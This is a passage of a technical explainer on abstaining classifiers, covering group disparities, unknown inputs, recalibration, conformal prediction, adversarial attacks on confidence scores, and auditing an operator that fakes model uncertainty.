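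Users of zero-shot models can also add class names at any time, which changes the scores without changing the images. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated on 250 classes and then added 750 more, LAC's set coverage fell from 90% to 78–80%, while APS's coverage fell by at most 3.7 points. Adding classes lowers the probabilities of the old ones, so a fixed MSP threshold would also accept fewer images. The logit margin changes only if a new class enters the top two.

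### Accuracy gaps between groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering it for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using a network trained to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos showed blond men. Without abstention, the network misclassified more than half of the blond men, and a stricter MSP threshold lowered its accuracy even further on the ones it still classified.

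Their explanation uses a signed confidence: the confidence score if the answer is right, and minus the score if it is wrong. With two classes, the score is half the logit margin. At a threshold $\tau$, accepted right answers lie above $\tau$ and accepted wrong answers lie below $-\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of signed confidence in a group, the group's accuracy is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}.$$

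Jones and colleagues prove a result for symmetric distributions in which $\log F$ is concave up to the mean, such as normal distributions. Raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy on accepted inputs if its accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never raises it if its accuracy without abstention is below 50%. In the second case, the distribution is centred below zero, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

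Suppose group A has 900 inputs and group B has 100. Signed confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its mean is 1.5 in A and −0.25 in B. A threshold of $\tau = 1$ corresponds to an MSP of 0.88.

| | Right, no abstention | Wrong, no abstention | Accuracy | Right, $\tau = 1$ | Wrong, $\tau = 1$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 840 | 60 | 93% | 622 | 6 | 99% |
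| Group B | 40 | 60 | 40% | 11 | 23 | 32% |
| Everyone | 880 | 120 | 88% | 633 | 29 | 96% |

Average accuracy rises by eight points, but accuracy in group B falls by eight points. Group B gets an answer only 34% of the time, compared with 70% for group A.

A group with more than 50% accuracy can still benefit too little from abstention. If B's mean were +0.25, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%. Jones and colleagues compare the threshold with a hypothetical rule that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores group when choosing them. Under that rule, B's accuracy would be about 87%. They prove that a threshold never gives the worse group higher accuracy than this rule does when the two groups' distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only in position.

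Real distributions are often skewed, so the theorem is only a partial explanation. On three of the five datasets Jones and colleagues tested, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as coverage decreased. On the fifth, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. Four of the five tasks have only two classes, so on those, switching to a margin or to inclusive APS singletons would not have changed the ranking. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

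Later work reached similar conclusions. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that uncertainty-based abstention improved income predictions overall, but false-negative rates still differed between groups by up to 40 percentage points, with white men and Black women at the extremes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so classifiers may also abstain more often on people in these groups.

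When groups have different error rates at the same threshold, the overall error rate depends on the mix of groups. If group B grows from 10% to 30% of inputs in the example above, the overall error rate rises from 4% to about 12%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

### Inputs from no known class

Softmax has no output for "none of these" because its probabilities must sum to one over the known classes. A pet classifier given a photo of a car therefore still outputs pet probabilities. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) also ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.844, and so do logits of −6, −8 and −9, which might suggest that no class fits.

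Training doesn't prevent high scores on unfamiliar inputs either. Cross-entropy trains a network to give good probabilities on data like its training set, but doesn't directly constrain its outputs elsewhere. The last layer is linear, so doubling an input's features doubles its logits if the bias terms are zero. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 8, 4 and 2, and the MSP rises from 0.844 to 0.98. An unknown object that strongly activates a few familiar features can therefore get a very confident answer. Margins and APS use the same logits, and a gate trained only on known classes has had no examples of unknown ones.

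Scores developed to detect unknown classes can be worse at detecting ordinary errors. Xia and Bouganis explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that a detector has to separate unknown inputs from all known ones, while a selective classifier has to separate right answers from everything else, including wrong answers on known classes. Giving those wrong answers higher scores therefore improves the detector but harms the selective classifier.

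The energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, measures the overall level of the logits. Like the maximum logit, it can therefore rank an input whose top classes are nearly tied above one with a clear winner.

Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with nine sets of unknown images. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from ordinary errors and from unknown images.

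| Score | Ordinary errors | Unknown, average of nine sets | Unknown, similar classes | Unknown, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.893 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 | 0.789 | 0.998 |
| GradNorm | 0.602 | 0.852 | 0.629 | 0.976 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 0.904 | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.982 |

ViM adds feature information to the energy score, and GradNorm combines information from the softmax outputs and the features. Both detect random noise very well, but they are much worse than MSP at detecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

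Whether MSP or energy is the better choice depends on the share of inputs that are unknown, which few users know in advance. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, MSP accepts 52% of errors on known images and 43% of unknown images, while energy accepts 70% and 35%. The networks were wrong on 19% of known images, so energy accepts fewer errors and unknown images in total only if more than about 30% of all inputs are unknown.

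SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, keeps the MSP ranking unless a second score marks the input as unusual:

$$C = -(1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right).$$

One option for $S_2$ is the negative of the residual, the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on known images and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. For a typical image, the second factor is about 1.05, so the ranking depends mainly on MSP. If $S_2$ is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4, and an image with an MSP of 0.95 ranks like a typical image with an MSP of about 0.60.

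SIRC detected ordinary errors almost as well as MSP and did better on most unknown images, though not on those from classes similar to the known ones. It is a sensible addition to MSP because it needs no examples of unknown classes. Replacing MSP with a feature score is riskier. Gogulapati found that a feature distance did worse than MSP on ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, but didn't test whether it does enough better on changed inputs to make up for this.

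### Recalibrating on new labels

Labelled examples of the new inputs let the user choose a new threshold and restore the guarantee, but they don't improve the score's ranking of predictions. Recalibrating on heavily clouded satellite images would mostly show that no useful threshold exists.

Priye and colleagues tested recalibration when the inputs stay the same but some confident answers that were right become wrong. This can happen when a company changes which team handles a request. When 5% of the confident, right answers became wrong, recalibrating with new labels restored the share of right answers to 91.3%, but coverage was only 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed, and the system refused everything.

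The need for recalibration can also be hard to notice. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which had labels for 5% of traffic, detected a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

When labels for the new inputs are unavailable, calibrating on a harder dataset can sometimes work instead. Sharma and Dutta calibrated APS thresholds on sketches and got 90.6–91.9% set coverage on the newly collected photos. But a substitute isn't guaranteed to be harder than the real inputs.

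### Weighting the old labels

Weighting reuses the old calibration data but counts each example in proportion to how much more or less common its kind has become. Rabanser and Papernot list it as one remedy for the part of the oracle gap that comes from changed inputs. In the example with groups A and B, each B input gets a weight of $30/10 = 3$ and each A input gets a weight of $70/90 \approx 0.78$. At $\tau = 1$, the weighted number of errors is $6 \times 0.78 + 23 \times 3 \approx 74$ and the weighted number of answers is $628 \times 0.78 + 34 \times 3 \approx 590$. The estimated error rate is therefore about 12%, which matches the true rate without any new labels.

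But 69 of the 74 weighted errors come from only 23 real ones, so the estimate is noisy. Weighted counts also don't follow a binomial distribution, so the exact bound doesn't apply. Priye and colleagues avoided this by randomly discarding calibration examples until the rest matched the new mix, which leaves a smaller sample with ordinary counts.

For the request classifier with 30% out-of-scope traffic, this raised the share of answers that were right from 75.3% to 93.5%, at 45.5% coverage, when the new mix was known exactly. With estimated weights, coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but only 86.7% of answers were right, below the 90% target.

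Weighting works only if the classifier is still right as often as before on inputs of the same kind. It can't correct for the changed answers in Priye and colleagues' other experiment, because the inputs look the same, so every weight would be 1.

### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

Conformal methods can calibrate each class separately. They compare each candidate label's score with a threshold computed only from calibration examples of that class, so the user doesn't need to know the new input's true class. If the data are exchangeable, the prediction sets then have the target coverage for every class, on average over calibration sets.

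The table shows how this affected CLIP on sketches. Conf-OT realigns the scores of calibration images and a batch of new images.

| Calibration | What it needs from the new images | Set coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photos | Nothing | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per class from photos | Nothing | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT | An unlabelled batch | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
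| One threshold per class from sketches | Labels for every class | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Thresholds set on photos failed on sketches because they were almost unrelated to the thresholds the sketches required. Raising the overall coverage target to 99.9% didn't work either. Coverage for the worst class reached only 31%, and the average prediction set contained 453 labels.

Labelled sketches helped, but many were needed. With five or fewer per class, every set contained all 1,000 labels. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class reached 50–55%. Part of this shortfall is due to chance. For example, with ten labels per class and a 90% target, a class's threshold is the highest of its ten scores. The probability that all ten fall below the class's median score is $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. So among 1,000 classes, about one should have a true coverage below 50% even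 when the method works perfectly.

For a single-label system, the equivalent is a separate threshold for each group the system can recognise. Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples this takes. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10%, the true risk is 5%, and the user wants an 80% chance of passing the exact binomial test at 95% confidence. One group needs 179 accepted examples. Fifty groups need 450 each, because all fifty guarantees must hold at once. If the true risk is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. In their test of a recommendation system with a 90% target, coverage was 32% under one overall guarantee but only 4% under separate guarantees for 18 genres.

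Separate thresholds also can't fix a bad ranking within a group. In the example with 40% accuracy in group B, every threshold gives B an accuracy of 40% or less, so meeting a 90% target requires abstaining on every input from B. Jones and colleagues instead retrained their networks to minimise the loss of the worst group, which requires group labels during training. Without abstention, the retrained networks' accuracy varied much less between groups, and a single MSP threshold generally improved accuracy in every group.

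## Can an attacker control which inputs are refused?

Someone who can alter inputs slightly can largely decide which ones an abstaining classifier answers. The attacker may want a wrong answer accepted, such as approval for a borrower who will default, or right answers refused, which floods human reviewers with easy cases. An attacker can also disturb the confidence ranking, raising confidence in wrong answers and lowering it in right ones, without changing any predicted label. An operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice, because accuracy stays the same.

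### Why small changes move the score

MSP, both margins and the running total behind APS depend on the input only through the logits, so anything that moves the logits can move the score. If the attacker changes each input value $x_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in a smooth score $\kappa$ is about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

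The sum can be large because images contain so many values. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose moving any one of them across its whole range, from 0 to 1, changes the logit margin by only 0.01. Changing every value by 0.005 in the most harmful direction then moves the margin by about 7.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the margin by about 0.02, so a network can tolerate random noise and still be easy to attack.

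The effort an attack requires depends on its aim. For example, a two-class system might answer only when the logit margin is at least 2. If it classifies an input correctly with a margin of 3, an attacker must reduce the margin by just over 1 to cause a refusal and by 3 to change the label. Getting the wrong label accepted takes a shift of 5, because the margin must fall to zero and then reach 2 in favour of the wrong class. Causing refusals is therefore the easiest of these attacks, and the threshold makes it harder to get a new error accepted.

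A learned gate gives the attacker another function to target. Lowering the gate's output below its threshold causes a refusal, even if the classifier's logits barely change. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must make the classifier err and keep the gate's output above the threshold, but the classifier and gate often share features, so one change to the input can affect both.

### The same labels in a worse order

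*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) tests an attack that changes how inputs rank by confidence but not their predicted labels. The attack perturbs inputs to lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones, using a smaller perturbation whenever a label would flip. In the ten-input example from the start, the worst outcome would rank the three wrong answers as the most confident (0001111111). Accuracy would still be 70%, but AURC would rise from 0.141 to 0.629.

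The table shows AURC for two ImageNet classifiers with MSP. The last two rows follow from the networks' error rates.

| Attacker | Largest change per colour value | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| Sees only predicted labels | 0.0005 | 0.142 | 0.079 |
| Sees only predicted labels | 0.005 | 0.437 | 0.185 |
| Sees only predicted labels | 0.05 | 0.457 | 0.301 |
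| Knows the whole network | 0.0005 | 0.269 | 0.292 |
| Knows the whole network | 0.005 | 0.555 | 0.553 |
| *Random order* | | 0.240 | 0.223 |
| *Worst possible order* | | 0.582 | 0.558 |

An attacker with full knowledge of the network came close to producing the worst possible ranking of images by confidence. Among the 20% of images on which EfficientNet-B0 was most confident, almost every answer was wrong. An attacker who saw only labels used ten other ResNet-50 networks to work out the changes, which probably explains why the attack affected ResNet-50 more than EfficientNet-B0.

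The attack is harder in practice because the attacker has to know which answers are right, or have another model that can guess. Saving the input as an ordinary image file would also erase the smallest changes, such as 0.0005, because the file rounds brightness to one of 256 levels about 0.004 apart.

Ensembles helped against small changes but not larger ones. For an attacker who knew the networks, a change of 0.0005 raised the AURC of five averaged ResNet-50s to 0.155, compared with 0.269 for a single one. A change of 0.005 raised the ensemble's AURC to 0.523. An EfficientNet-B0 trained on attacked images similarly had an AURC of 0.145 at 0.0005 and 0.570 at 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that such training gives no significant protection, which seems right for the larger change but too strong for the smaller one.

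SelectiveNet's gate was just as vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, a version based on VGG-16 had a selective risk of 0.67% at 77.8% coverage. Attacking the gate with image changes of up to 0.005 raised the risk to 7.72%. Attacking the softmax output instead raised it to 8.29%, even though the gate still chose which inputs to answer. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all images, so the highest possible selective risk at that coverage was 8.30%, which means the gate accepted nearly every error under the softmax attack.

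These experiments adjusted the threshold to keep coverage constant. With a fixed threshold, lowering the confidence of right answers would also reduce coverage, and an operator could notice the drop. An attacker who only raised the confidence of wrong answers would not cause this drop.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the network on attacked inputs. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six existing versions of it as selective classifiers, using entropy as the score. The table shows three versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The AUROC values were calculated from the published accuracy and AUGRC, using the formula that links the three.

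| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Coverage at 5% risk, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 84.6% | 52.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 26% |
| IKL-AT | 82.9% | 55.4% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 23% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.2% | 49.9% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 18% |

Uncertainty still seems to separate right answers from wrong ones under attack, although Sournac and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The AUROC implied by their numbers is higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Coverage at 5% risk is low mainly because about half of the answers are wrong, and even a good ranking can't exclude so many errors without refusing most inputs.

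The AUROC is probably high because AutoAttack only tries to change the label. An image that has just crossed into the wrong class has a small margin, so the system can still refuse it. An attacker who also aimed for high confidence could get more misclassified images accepted, so these coverages may be optimistic.

Sournac and colleagues' own training method, EV-AT, also penalises changes in the network's confidence between a clean image and its attacked version. With basic data augmentation, EV-AT was slightly less accurate under attack than IKL-AT (55.4% against 56.2%) but had a better AUGRC (0.107 against 0.113), so the AUGRC gain must come from a better ranking.

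### Is it easier to refuse an attack than to classify it?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to refuse a suspicious input than to classify it correctly. A detector here is a classifier that can refuse inputs. It succeeds on an input at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the clean input correctly and either correctly labels or refuses every version changed by up to $\varepsilon$.

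From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never refuses and is right on at least the same share of inputs, under changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean input $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it refuses, search every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector does label, and use that label.

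The search always finds a label, because $x$ itself is within range. The label is always right, because every point in the search is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, and the detector gives no wrong labels within that distance.

The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't cover attacks that place a small sticker on an image, because the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey that inequality. The search is far too slow for a deep network, so the result doesn't provide a practical classifier. A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that resists changes of $\varepsilon/2$ into a slow detector that resists changes of $\varepsilon$.

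The theorem can help test whether a claim is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly had 75% accuracy under input changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade the detector.

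The 12 claims could be true if a slow classifier can, in principle, be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely because a lack of data, not of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. The best mathematically proven robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 fit this view. They were 39% for a classifier against perturbations of 4/255 and 37% for a detector against perturbations of 8/255.

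So claims that abstention defeats adversarial examples are suspect if they imply that it much more than doubles the input change a classifier can tolerate. But refusing a clean input is a failure under the theorem's definition, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system that answers only 30% of clean inputs and is almost never wrong under attack. The theorem also gives no guarantee against an attacker who wants refusals, since a detector that refuses every altered input is treated as a complete success.

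### Widening the conformal threshold

The usual conformal guarantee doesn't hold under attack, because attacked inputs aren't exchangeable with clean calibration data. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022), prediction sets built with the LAC score and a 90% coverage target contained the true label for 27% of attacked inputs on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

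One remedy is to raise the threshold $q$ by the most that an attack could raise a label's score. Suppose no change to the input with a Euclidean length of up to $\delta$ can raise any score by more than $M$. If the true label's score on the clean input is at most $q$, its score on the attacked input is at most $q + M$. The clean score is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so sets built with the threshold $q + M$ contain the true label with at least that probability.

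$M$ is hard to find for an ordinary network, so Gendler and colleagues smooth the score. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, average the scores, and apply $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A known theorem gives $M = \delta/\sigma$. More noise reduces the widening but also makes the classifier less accurate. They found that $\sigma = 2\delta$ worked well, which makes $M = 0.5$.

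For example, suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.80 on the average LAC score, so that a label needs an average softmax output of at least 20% to enter the set. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.84$, the widened threshold is $\Phi(0.84 + 0.5) = 0.91$, and a label now needs only 9%. The set for an input with average outputs of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 grows from one label to two, so a singleton rule would refuse the input even if nobody had attacked it.

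### Larger sets and fewer answers

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found a gap in this guarantee, because the proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, which a computer can only estimate from a sample. They use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error, once for the clean input and once for the attacked one. The table shows this correction applied to the example above, with a failure probability of 0.001 for each input.

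| Noise samples per input | Threshold on the average score | Softmax output needed to enter the set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.91 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 256 | Above 1 | None, every label enters |

With 256 samples, the number Gendler and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, every set contains every label. Yan and colleagues got the same result when they tested the corrected method. They made the sets smaller by reshaping the score so that fewer calibration examples lie just above the threshold, or by training the network for robust sets. At best, the sets shrank by a factor of 4.36 on CIFAR-10, 5.46 on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 on ImageNet. Because the sets had contained every label, this still leaves about 2.3, 18 and 59 labels, so a rule that accepts only single-label sets would probably refuse most inputs on the two larger tasks.

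APS also produces large sets here. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) reports that Gendler and colleagues' method with the APS score gave about 30 labels per set on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. The paper's own method offers a weaker guarantee, covering most possible changes to an input instead of the worst one, and its sets were about 20 labels smaller on average.

Later methods mostly need less computation. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) got smaller sets with about 150 noise samples per CIFAR-10 image, while earlier methods needed around 10,000. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead uses software that calculates bounds on a network's outputs, an approach that also covers attacks in which the change to each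 pixel is limited separately.

A less conservative option is to use the smoothed score without widening the threshold. Gendler and colleagues got 87–88% set coverage under attack this way with LAC, and could calculate a lower limit on coverage in advance. Part of the improvement came from training the networks on noisy images.

The robust conformal guarantee, like the ordinary one, limits the error rate over all inputs together. When few inputs receive a single-label prediction set, it only weakly limits the error rate among those inputs.

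An attacker can realistically aim to make single-label prediction sets rarer. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that maximises a smooth count of the labels that score at least as high as the true one. The attacker needs to know the true label but not the system's threshold or coverage target. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, the attack produced larger sets than earlier attacks.

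*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that TRADES and MART, two improved forms of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack but often gave larger APS prediction sets than the basic form.

### When the operator is the adversary

An organisation can also misuse its own abstention rule. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract regulators' attention, so the lender makes its model "uncertain" about them and sends them into a long review that many will abandon.

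Their attack, Mirage, retrains the model on the chosen group with nearly flat target probabilities that still favour the right class $y$. With $C$ classes, the target is

$$t_y = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad t_k = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} \text{ for every other class } k.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the target favours the correct class. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the targets are 0.55 and 0.45. An MSP threshold of 0.6 would refuse nearly everyone in the group, although the model predicts their outcomes as accurately as before.

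The table shows three of the tests. The calibration gap is the difference between average confidence and accuracy among all predictions in the confidence range that Mirage targets.

| Task | Group made "uncertain" | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Calibration gap | Proof time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
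| Income above $50,000 | Married, in professional jobs | 76.32%, 76.25% | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age group from a photo | White men | 61.68%, 61.75% | 0.33 | 333 seconds |

Checking calibration, unlike checking accuracy, can reveal the manipulation, because the model is right much more often than its confidence suggests. A high refusal rate for one group isn't enough evidence of manipulation, since a model can be genuinely uncertain about a group that was rare in its training data.

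A company may not want to show its model to an auditor, and the auditor can't trust confidence scores that the company reports. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. The company first commits to one model, so that it can't swap in another. It then proves that this model produced the predictions on the auditor's reference data and that the calibration gap in every confidence range is below an agreed limit, while the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

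The limit has to be strict. A limit of 0.10 would miss the manipulation in the income test, because many other people legitimately have confidence near 0.55 and dilute the gap. A larger $\varepsilon$ also makes Mirage harder to detect, but separates the targeted group less clearly from everyone else. The audit can miss the manipulation entirely if the reference data contain too few people from the group, so auditors need some idea of who might be a target. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

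The time and data these proofs require are a problem for large models. At 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photo, checking 1,000 photos would take almost four days and transfer 1.27 terabytes. The proofs for the loan and income models require much less of both, and this abuse seems most likely in those kinds of decisions.

An operator could also evade the audit by making the model less accurate for the group, so that its low confidence is justified and the calibration check passes. To catch this, an auditor would also have to compare accuracy between groups, ideally against a model that someone else had trained.
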